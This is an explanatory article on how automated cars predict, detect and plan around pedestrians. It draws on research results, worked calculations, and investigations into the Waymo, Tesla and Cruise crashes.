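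Real results have a similar spread. Avineri and colleagues used drone recordings of one junction in Aachen, Germany. They observed each pedestrian for 1.6 seconds and forecast the next 2.4. Their best model had an average error of 0.49 metres at the end of the forecast, but 9.6 per cent of its forecasts were more than a metre out, and those were out by 1.5 metres on average.

They also changed the training to penalise large errors more heavily. For a model that used only positions, this reduced the mean final error by 8.5 per cent and the number of final errors over a metre by 19.8 per cent. This suggests that developers can reduce the worst errors by more than the average shows. The direction of an error also matters, because a pedestrian who is a metre further into the road than forecast may be in front of the car, while a metre further along the pavement brings them no closer to it.

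When a predictor offers several paths, many benchmarks score only the one closest to what the pedestrian did, as *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) explains. A predictor that offers 20 paths gets full credit if one of them is right, even if it gave that path a tiny probability. But the planner has to choose a speed before anyone knows which path is right.

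### Moving a predictor to another place

A predictor trained on pedestrians in one city may not work well elsewhere. Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven predictors on one of two pedestrian datasets, JAAD or PIE, and tested them on the other. All of them did much worse than on the dataset they were trained on, and some did worse than random guesses weighted by how often people crossed.

For each test set, they also averaged the outputs of models trained on the different datasets and compared the confidence scores with the share of correct answers. The average gap ranged from 2 to 24 percentage points. Even the smallest gap is as large as the 2 per cent estimate in the mid-block example, so a planner could not safely use such scores in the harm calculation.

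The study dates from 2022, and newer models may transfer better. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) reports results for models trained on both datasets together, but that tests whether a model can learn two datasets at once, which is easier than making accurate predictions on a third that was not in its training data.

Some places also make pedestrians harder to predict. Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, recorded about 5,000 pedestrians in dense Indian traffic, often with no signal or crosswalk. They measured AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a model gives a higher score to someone who crosses than to someone who doesn't.

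| Predictor | JAAD | PIE | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPA | 79% | 86% | 71% |
| MaskPCPA | 82% | 86% | 61% |
| SF-GRU | 77% | 79% | 59% |

The Indian dataset has its own training portion, so the lower scores there are probably due more to harder traffic than to unfamiliar traffic. MaskPCPA matched or beat PCPA on the two older datasets but scored ten points lower than PCPA on the Indian one. A ranking of predictors on Toronto data may therefore be a poor guide to which one to use elsewhere.

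Zhang and colleagues had more success applying models trained in one country to pedestrians in another. They used virtual-reality recordings of 60 people in Germany and 60 in Japan crossing the same simulated street. The Japanese participants waited longer (a median of 12.7 seconds against 9.5 where there was no zebra crossing) and chose larger gaps in traffic. But a network trained on data from either country predicted the gaps people in the other would accept with an average error of about 1.1 seconds, almost the same as a network trained on local data.

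One likely reason is that this network received measured gaps, waiting times and walking speeds instead of camera images. The street and the traffic were also identical in both countries, and no car could injure anyone. The result suggests that some crossing habits carry over between countries when the setting stays the same. On real streets, the width, signals, drivers and cameras change too.

### Groups, hesitation and turning back

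People also cross because others do. Zhang and colleagues added virtual pedestrians who sometimes crossed in a risky four-second gap in traffic. When these pedestrians were present, the median gap that German participants accepted fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds. The Japanese median stayed at 6.5 seconds, but the most daring quarter of Japanese participants accepted gaps of 4.5 seconds or less, down from 5.5. A predictor that treats each person separately will miss this influence, and most pedestrians in the Indian recordings were in groups of two or more.

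People can also change their minds after the forecast is made. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) lists documented habits including slowing or pausing at the kerb to judge the traffic, and running forward or stepping back when danger arises during a crossing. Stepping back is especially a problem when a car plans to pass behind someone. If a woman walking at 1.2 metres per second turns round and walks back at the same speed, 1.5 seconds later she is 3.6 metres from where a straight-line forecast put her, and possibly in the car's planned path.

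Bokkasam and colleagues describe people in India who continually adjust their speed and path as they cross between moving vehicles, which researchers call rolling behaviour. SGNet, a model that predicts pedestrians' paths, had a mean squared error of 227 squared pixels when the pedestrian and the recording car did not influence each other and 581 when they did. Taking square roots, the error rose from roughly 15 to 24 pixels, even though the researchers scored only the best of 20 predicted paths. Interaction affected the model's error more than darkness or the lack of signals did.

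Pedestrians respond to the car, so a forecast of what they will do depends on what the car plans to do. If the car keeps its speed, a man at the kerb waits and the forecast that he would wait looks correct, but if it slows, he may take that as an invitation and cross. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), an experiment with simulated automated vehicles, more than 90 per cent of participants facing a car that yielded began to cross when it had stopped or nearly stopped. A planner should therefore use a separate forecast for each speed it is considering. Recordings offer limited help because they show only how people responded to what one driver did.

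Pedestrians can hesitate when it is unclear whether a vehicle will yield. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a vehicle turning left, nine of them with automated vehicles. Several people slowed as the automated car entered the junction at a steady speed, perhaps because it showed no sign of yielding, whereas human drivers often slowed earlier. A smooth approach, which passengers may like, can leave a pedestrian unsure what to do, though nine cases are too few to establish how often this happens.

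It is also unclear whether people generally treat automated cars differently from other cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual-reality study in France in which people hesitated longer before crossing in front of automated cars, and an Australian survey in which 493 people said they would cross more readily. The French result is probably the better guide to behaviour, because people may not act as they say they would in a questionnaire. Neither study shows how people will act once automated cars are familiar.

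### Learned forecasts and worst-case bounds

One way to handle this uncertainty is to calculate everywhere a person could go instead of predicting where they will go. A reachable set contains every position a person could occupy by a given time, usually under a limit on speed or acceleration. If someone can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, the set after t seconds is a circle with a radius of 3t metres. The planner then looks for a path that stays outside the circle at every moment.

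This method needs no examples of people turning back, dashing out or following a friend, because the circle already includes those movements. It also prevents a planner from ignoring a movement because its probability is small. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) reports calculating such sets three seconds ahead in at most 0.1 seconds on a vehicle's computers, so computing time need not be an obstacle.

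The area a pedestrian could reach before a car gets past is too large for the car to avoid in practice. A car travelling at 25 mph needs 14.5 metres to stop. At that distance from a pedestrian, a five-metre-long car takes about 1.7 seconds to get completely past. A person running at 3 metres per second covers 5.2 metres in that time, so a car that had to rule out any collision could not pass anyone within about five metres of its path. Slowing to 15 mph hardly helps, because the car stops in less distance but takes longer to pass. To be certain of stopping before someone two metres away could reach its path, the car would have to travel at under 3 mph.

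A car that avoided everywhere a pedestrian could reach would barely move on a city street with people on the pavement. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) makes the more general point that worst-case methods guarantee safety but tend to be too conservative for useful planning. Developers can shrink the area the car must avoid by assuming that people obey traffic rules, but then the guarantee no longer covers someone who crosses illegally.

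Learned forecasts let a car drive normally past the great majority of people, who stay on the pavement. They can also use cues such as a glance or a change of stride, which a simple circle around everywhere the person could reach leaves out. But they do worst on the rare crossings, where a mistake matters most. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method between these two approaches. It sorts recorded paths into modes of behaviour and calculates the area a pedestrian could reach in each mode, which is smaller than a single area calculated for all behaviour. The smaller area is useful only while the person stays in the chosen mode, so it can't be relied on when someone abruptly decides to cross.

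A planner can also use both methods by following the learned forecast while always keeping a fail-safe manoeuvre that the worst-case bound allows. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) recommends this kind of division, with better prediction improving comfort and traffic flow and the bound protecting safety. This works well when there is plenty of space. But beside a busy pavement, no fail-safe manoeuvre at ordinary speed satisfies the strict bound, so developers must still decide which movements are unlikely enough to ignore.

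## What can a car do about a person it cannot yet see?

A predictor can't forecast the path of someone no sensor has detected. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had come out from between two stopped vehicles near an elementary school. She reported minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

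### The collision on 24th Street

The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary summary that draws on video from a school security camera and from the car. At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street and had nobody on board. It turned left onto 24th Street and headed north at 17 mph, in daylight on a dry road.

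Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the far side from the robotaxi. She moved to the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The robotaxi was approaching from the Suburban's side of the gap, so the Suburban probably hid her until she was almost in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her near its right headlight. She was crossing from its left, so she would probably have been clear a fraction of a second later.

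The NTSB's account differs from the better-known one in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened NHTSA's investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's document says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, and that several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), puts the SUV in the opposing lane of travel and does not call it double-parked, which fits the NTSB's version. The NTSB is the better source on the SUV's position because it had the video, though there may still have been double-parked vehicles elsewhere on the street.

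Some press coverage also suggested that the car had been speeding. The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, reasons that a car doing 17 mph there had probably broken the lower limit just before. It may have, but the NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone. Speeding up from 15 to 17 mph takes about nine metres at a gentle 0.7 metres per second squared, and the car travelled roughly that far in the 25 mph zone before it began to brake. Newton also says the NTSB found no evidence of speeding, but the agency's preliminary summary draws no conclusion either way.

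### Waymo's modelled driver

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that a peer-reviewed model predicts a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. These are Waymo's own figures. The NTSB gives no impact speed, and the 6 mph in the crash report also comes from Waymo.

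An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph, but a small difference in timing is enough to produce it. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The robotaxi therefore began braking 2.3 metres earlier. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, a car covers that distance in

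2.3 ÷ 7.6 ≈ 0.3 seconds

A computer could plausibly have a 0.3-second advantage over a person. Waymo did not publish the response time or braking rate it gave the modelled human, so outsiders can't check the 14 mph figure.

Waymo also did not name the model. It was probably NIEON, which Waymo (2022) introduced to represent a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model estimates when such a driver would respond to a hazard and how they would try to avoid it. Nobody drives like this all the time, so in one respect NIEON is a demanding standard. A real driver who was looking at the school gate might not have braked at all before hitting the girl.

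The standard is lenient in one way, however. NIEON covers only what happens after a conflict begins, and it takes its starting speed and position from the automated car under evaluation. The modelled human in Santa Monica was therefore also driving past the queue at 17 mph. The comparison can show that Waymo's car reacted faster than a person would have, but not that a person would have been driving at that speed.

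### Would a careful driver have been going more slowly?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent human would have slowed down for the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. He also points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he adds that a claim that nobody could have avoided a crash can be unconvincing if a careful, competent driver would have responded to the risk beforehand.

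If half a second passed between the girl's appearance and the start of braking, then by Waymo's figures she was 7.4 metres ahead of the car when she appeared. A simple calculation that keeps this distance fixed and varies the car's speed shows how much the approach speed mattered.

| Speed before braking | Impact speed, responding as fast as the robotaxi | Impact speed, responding 0.3 seconds later |
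|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

If the robotaxi had kept to the 15 mph limit for another 40 feet, it would probably have stopped short of her. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, and 15² (225) is less than 17² − 6² (253), so the result holds for any response time and braking rate, provided they are the same at both speeds. At 12 mph, even the slower-reacting human would have stopped, so driving 5 mph slower would have helped more than the robotaxi's quicker reaction.

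The calculation leaves out another benefit of a lower speed, which is that the car would have been further back when she ran out. It also doesn't show how careful drivers behave on that street. The robotaxi was already 8 mph below the limit, which might count as caution, but it may just have been accelerating after turning at a junction only about 30 metres from the gap. Measuring how fast human drivers pass the same queue on other school mornings would help show whether its speed was cautious, though an average would include careless drivers too.

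Koopman's case also depends on what the car could detect before the girl appeared. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports the police's preliminary view that she crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard. The car had also just dropped off a passenger outside the school, so its location and the time of day were enough to indicate that children might be nearby. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show more context.

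NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It asked Waymo how often its vehicles drive through school zones, how they identify those zones, and how they detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions, but the answers are blank.

Neither investigation has a published final finding. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, but it intends to issue safety recommendations. In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation without reporting a result.

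Waymo has adopted language close to Koopman's. In June Waymo (2026) announced ReD, or Reference Driver, a newer model developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, and described it as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark for collision avoidance". ReD uses active inference, a theory in which people act to bring about what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. Such a model could in principle slow down before a blind spot, because going slower gives it time to find out what is there. But if Waymo starts ReD at the automated car's own speed, as it does with NIEON, the comparison will again leave out the car's choice of speed, which is what Koopman criticises. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* summarises his argument as saying that a careful driver slows down before any child runs out, expecting that one might.

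### Planning for a person who may not be there

Engineers call the automated version of this habit occlusion-aware planning. The planner sets a speed that allows for someone emerging from a hidden area.

The software first identifies the areas its sensors can't see by tracing lines outward from each sensor and marking every area that no line reaches. Beside the queue in Santa Monica, these areas would have included most of the space between the vehicles and the pavement behind them. The software then discards areas where nobody could be, such as a gap too narrow for a person.

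Next, the planner places an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each remaining hidden area that borders the car's path and calculates that pedestrian's reachable set, as it could for a visible one. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* treats possible hidden road users this way. The planner then rejects any speed at which the car could neither stop before the imaginary pedestrian reached the car's path nor get past first.

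The software repeats the process several times a second because the view keeps changing. Suppose a sensor will pass two metres to the side of a queue, and a child is standing in a gap, one metre beyond the rear corner of an SUV. When the sensor is six metres before the corner, it can see 0.33 metres into the gap at the child's position, and when it is two metres before the corner, it can see one metre in. Once the sensor detects that the gap is empty, the software can remove the imaginary pedestrian and let the car speed up.

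Changing the car's position in the lane also helps. If the car moves a metre further from the queue, a child running at 3 metres per second takes another third of a second to reach its path. That is about the same as the time difference between the robotaxi and Waymo's modelled human, and moving over has almost no drawback where the lane is wide enough.

### A safe speed and what it costs

Suppose a child becomes visible six metres ahead. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in a sight distance d:

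v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

A car that responds in half a second and brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, can stop within six metres if it is going no faster than 6.3 metres per second, or 14 mph. A car doing 17 mph would hit the child at about 12 mph, and one doing 25 mph would hit her at 24 mph, because it would travel nearly all of the six metres before its brakes came on.

Driving past 100 metres of queued or parked cars takes 9 seconds at 25 mph and 16 seconds at 14 mph. The 7-second delay is trivial on one block beside a school. If the car slowed this much on every street lined with parked cars, a two-kilometre trip along such streets would take more than two minutes longer.

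On a busy road, slower traffic also means that fewer vehicles get through. The greatest flow that one lane can carry is roughly

flow = v ÷ (L + vT)

where L is the length of road that a stationary car takes up, including a small gap, and T is the time that drivers leave to the car in front. If L is 7 metres and T is 1.5 seconds, a lane carries about 1,690 vehicles an hour at 25 mph and 1,380 at 14 mph, a loss of 18 per cent. (A quiet residential street seldom has that much traffic, so there the delay to each car is the main cost.)

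Even at 14 mph, the car would hit a child who appears three metres ahead, because it covers that distance before its brakes respond. To stop within three metres, it would have to be travelling below 9 mph. A planner that allowed for a person stepping out at any distance would make the car crawl past every parked van. This is impractical for the same reason that a car can't avoid everywhere a visible pedestrian could reach.

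As with a visible pedestrian, the planner has to weigh the probability that someone will step out against the drawbacks of slowing down. The car's sensors cannot detect what is in the hidden area, so the planner has to estimate that probability from context. Outside a school, a gap between two cars is far more likely to hide a child at 8:30 on a weekday morning than at midnight. A car can easily get the location and time from a map and a clock, and a crossing guard or a group of children on the pavement provides further evidence.

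A speed limit is a cruder way to use context. In Santa Monica, the 15 mph zone ended partway along the queue of cars, and the girl got out of a car beyond the zone. A planner that only obeys the posted limit would allow 25 mph there, while one that assigns a higher probability to children near any queue outside a school would keep the speed down until the car had passed the last vehicle.

### Stopped school buses

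When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, American traffic law generally requires drivers to stop and wait, whether or not they can see a child. Someone may be crossing from behind the bus, and under this rule a car does not have to estimate how likely that is.

Waymo's cars have had trouble following this rule. According to Reuters, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo says it has improved how its vehicles behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026.

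NHTSA says the defect could cause cars to pass a bus after slowing or stopping. This suggests that the cars often recognised a reason to stop but did not wait long enough. A human driver who sees an empty road in front of a bus may be tempted to do the same, but the law forbids it because a brief stop does not make a child behind the bus any easier to see.

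## Would better sensors solve the problem?

No sensor on a car can see a child behind a bus. When a person is in plain view but one sensor records too little, another kind might record more. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that because people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cars should be able to drive with cameras and artificial ones.

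Human drivers prove that visible light carries enough information for driving in most conditions. Engineers also designed signs, lane markings and brake lights for human eyes, and a car with lidar still needs a camera to tell a red light from a green one. But human drivers also rely on a human brain, so their success doesn't show that today's cameras and networks are enough, or that human performance is good enough in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths happen. Jalopnik asks why a car should go without sensors that detect things people can't.

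Cost is a reasonable argument against lidar, because a safety system helps only on the cars that have it. Suppose a camera system prevents 25 per cent of pedestrian crashes and a more expensive system with lidar prevents 40 per cent. If the camera system is cheap enough to put in four million cars and the lidar system in only one million, the camera system prevents two and a half times as many crashes. Falling lidar prices weaken this argument. Automotive lidars sold for tens of thousands of dollars in the early years of self-driving research, and some now sell for a few hundred.

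Musk's third argument is that sensors can conflict. He wrote that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar reduced the ratio of signal to noise. This sounds wrong, since software can always ignore a bad reading, but it can happen if the software doesn't know which reading is bad. If two sensors make independent errors, the typical error of their weighted average is

σ = √(w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²)

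where σ₁ and σ₂ are the sensors' typical errors and w is the weight on the first. Suppose a camera measures a pedestrian's sideways position to within 1 metre and a coarse radar to within 4 metres. With the best weights (94 per cent on the camera), the combined error is 0.97 metres, slightly better than the camera alone. With equal weights it is 2.06 metres, about twice as bad.

Adding radar can make a system worse if the software combines the readings badly. A better radar reduces this problem. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk acknowledged that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek says high-resolution radar is now widely available.

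Removing radar did not end unnecessary braking either. NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in Teslas nine months after the company started dropping radar, though some of the cars involved may still have had it.

### The case for several kinds of sensor

The main argument for mixing sensors is that they fail for different reasons. Sun glare can blind a camera but has no effect on radar. If a camera misses 5 per cent of pedestrians, a lidar misses 10 per cent, and the misses are independent, both miss the same person only 0.5 per cent of the time.

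Real misses are partly shared. If some common cause defeats both sensors in 2 per cent of encounters, and the rates above apply to the rest, the joint miss rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 2.5 per cent

which is five times the independent figure. A parked van is one such cause, because it blocks both sensors. Software can be another, if the networks that process both sensors' data learned from images and scans with few wheelchair users.

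The car also needs a rule for when only one sensor detects a person. Braking when either sensor detects someone gives the low miss rate but adds their false alarms together. Braking only when both do removes most false alarms but raises the miss rate to at least 14.5 per cent if the misses are independent. Developers therefore usually combine the sensors' underlying data or scores, so that a strong signal from one can make up for a weak signal from the other.

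Fog shows why the choice of sensors matters as well as their number. Jalopnik says that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, which is right about radar but too generous to lidar. Fog scatters near-infrared light about as much as visible light, and a lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice. If α is the rate at which fog removes light and R is the distance, then

share of contrast left for a camera = e^(−αR)

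share of a lidar pulse left after the round trip = e^(−2αR)

In fog with a visibility of about 100 metres, the extinction coefficient α is roughly 0.03 per metre. For a pedestrian 40 metres away, the camera keeps 30 per cent of the contrast and the lidar gets back 9 per cent of the signal it would have received in clear air. Automotive radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through with little loss.

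Radar has its own weakness with pedestrians. It measures speed along the line between the sensor and the object, but someone crossing the road moves mostly at right angles to that line. A woman walking at 1.2 metres per second, 40 metres ahead and 4 metres to one side, moves towards the radar at only 0.12 metres per second, so apart from the swing of her arms and legs, her radar signal is much like that of a signpost.

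### Measuring distance instead of inferring it

Lidar's other advantage is that it measures distance directly. A single camera system infers distance from cues such as apparent size, which can mislead it when a pedestrian is unusual. If a network relies on height alone and treats a 1.2-metre child as a 1.7-metre adult, it will estimate that the child is 28 metres away when the true distance is 20. That error is more than half the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph. Networks also use the point where the feet touch the road, which helps unless the road slopes or a parked car hides the feet.

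Two cameras can measure distance by comparing their views, as Subaru's do. The error grows with the square of the distance:

distance error = R² × e ÷ (f × B)

where e is the error in matching the two images, f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. With cameras 30 centimetres apart, a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance error is 0.7 metres at 40 metres and 4.2 metres at 100 metres. A lidar's error is typically a few centimetres at either distance, and it does not depend on whether the software has recognised the object.

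### Measured gains from extra sensors

Benchmark results support combining sensors, though the gain for ordinary pedestrians can be small. In *TransFusion*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared a lidar detector with a version that also used cameras. On nuScenes, adding cameras raised average precision from 86.1 to 88.4 for pedestrians and from 44.2 to 52.9 for bicycles. Lidar alone already detected pedestrians well, so there was less room for improvement.

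Adding lidar to cameras made a much larger difference in *BEVFusion* (2022), by Liu, Tang and colleagues. On night scenes from nuScenes, a camera detector averaged 13.5 over all object classes, a lidar detector 35.4, and a detector using both 42.8. The three detectors differed in design as well as in sensors. Camera detectors have also improved since 2022, so the gap is probably narrower today.

Thermal cameras record the infrared that warm objects emit, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, so they need neither daylight nor headlights. Skin at 33°C radiates about 37 per cent more energy than a road surface at 10°C. On a warm evening the road may be as hot as skin, which removes this contrast. Thick clothing also hides much of the body's heat. Window glass blocks these wavelengths, so a thermal camera can't sit behind the windscreen as an ordinary camera can.

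In *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2015) tested a detector on paired colour and thermal images taken from a car by day and night. Adding the thermal images cut its average miss rate by 15 per cent. The detector predates modern neural networks and still missed most pedestrians, so the result shows that thermal images contain extra information but is a poor guide to how much a current system would gain.

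Cars on sale show less of a pattern. The camera-only Subaru in IIHS's clothing experiment easily beat two cars that also had radar, so a well-designed camera system can outperform a worse one with more sensors. Testing one car with and without its extra sensors, with its software retrained for each arrangement, would be more informative. Comparing Tesla's crash record with Waymo's can't isolate the effect of sensors, because their software, operating areas and the role of the human driver also differ.

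### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in which Teslas using FSD had entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). NHTSA dates that crash to 28 November 2023. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the victim was a 71-year-old woman who had stopped to help at the scene of an earlier crash on an Arizona highway, and that the Tesla was driving toward a low sun.

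In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), usually the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one other injury. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

When Tesla switched to cameras alone, it added software meant to detect when camera visibility was too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that software fails to do so, rather than whether the lack of radar is itself a defect. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash.

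Such a late warning is almost useless. At 65 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to look up, understand the danger and start braking will travel 58 metres in that time and another 60 metres while stopping, assuming the same firm braking as before. The warning would have to come when the car was still about four seconds from the person. A driver who has stopped watching the road may need longer.

Software has trouble telling when a camera can't see properly, because an empty road and a hidden pedestrian can both produce no detections. It can look for other signs, such as low contrast or a large patch of saturated pixels, or a network can learn to recognise degraded images. Either method needs a threshold for warning the driver, and one low enough to give timely warnings can also trigger so many in haze that drivers ignore them. Software can also compare the camera's output with that of a second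 kind of sensor. If radar detects a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing, the camera may be degraded.

Tesla began updating the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to regulators. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labels may have led the company to report too few crashes.

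Tesla has described another remedy, direct photon counting, and claimed on an April 2025 earnings call that it eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA notes this claim in the document that closed the first phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The name suggests that the network receives raw counts from the camera's sensor instead of a processed picture.

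Giving the network raw photon counts instead of a processed picture could plausibly help. Suppose a pixel showing a person collects 400 photons and one showing the road behind collects 600. The difference of 200 is about six times the random noise. If glare adds 5,000 photons to both pixels, the difference is still 200 but only about twice the noise. Processing the picture might erase such a faint difference, while a network with the raw counts could recover it by combining many pixels. But once glare fills a pixel to its limit, it records no more photons, and no software can recover the difference. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had the updated degradation software.

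### What the investigation has not established

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency says appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss, but that is a guess from the title. The document could also be one engineer's proposal, or concern a situation unlike those in the nine crashes.

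The letter asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks Tesla to justify several public claims, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe such claims may be less ready to take over in the conditions where the cameras fail.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October, and the last step it lists in the visibility investigation is the March upgrade.

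NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect, and its published documents don't establish that radar or lidar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. The documents also don't include a crash rate. Whether nine crashes is a lot depends on how far Teslas drove on FSD in glare, fog and dust, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. The agency has asked for mileage by driving mode, but it would also need that mileage broken down by visibility. Only one of the crashes is known to have killed a pedestrian, so the investigation is better evidence about degraded camera visibility in general than about pedestrians.

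A better warning would also work only if the driver noticed it. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and its driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends reports that investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part. If his account is true, a yellow message on a screen probably would not have woken him.

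### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with lidar, radar and cameras dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the car, commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Exponent's report came out in January 2024.

The woman was crossing against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets. She had already passed through the robotaxi's lane when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her back into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked only just before impact, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. A forecast based on how people walk would not have predicted that she would end up there, though a driver who saw the Nissan about to hit her might have slowed down as a precaution.

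The car stopped after hitting the woman and then moved off again. It had lost accurate track of her as she fell, and its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. She was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because its diagnostics registered abnormal wheel motion, not because the software had located her.

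Exponent found that her feet and lower legs remained visible to a left-side wide-angle camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person. Few training images would show a pedestrian as a pair of legs protruding from under a car.

More sensors might have helped. Roof-mounted lidar can't see under the car, and a camera or pressure sensor beneath it could have detected that something was there. But the existing sensors had recorded enough to show that moving off was unsafe. The car had hit a person it had been tracking moments before and could no longer locate her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of collision had happened and would have checked before driving on.

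The rule about pulling over had a reasonable purpose, since a car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor scrape may cause another crash. It failed because the software treated its classification of the impact as certain. Staying put whenever a person might be under the car would have blocked some traffic but prevented the dragging. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision, using a software update and no new sensors.

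### Errors that perfect measurements would leave

Sensors that gave a car the exact position and speed of every surface in its line of sight, in any light or weather, would prevent some of the failures described so far but not others.

| Situation | Effect of perfect measurements |
|---|---|
| Dark coat on an unlit road | The car detects the person much earlier |
| Camera facing a low sun | The car keeps its view of the road |
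| Child mistaken for a more distant adult | The distance is correct even if the label is wrong |
| Person in a bulky costume | The car detects an obstacle but may still mislabel it |
| Man waiting at the kerb | The car knows his posture exactly but not whether he will step out |
| Child behind a parked van | No effect until part of the child comes into view |

Better sensors would not have fixed most of what went wrong in the Tempe crash, because Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg in time to stop but failed to predict that she would cross.

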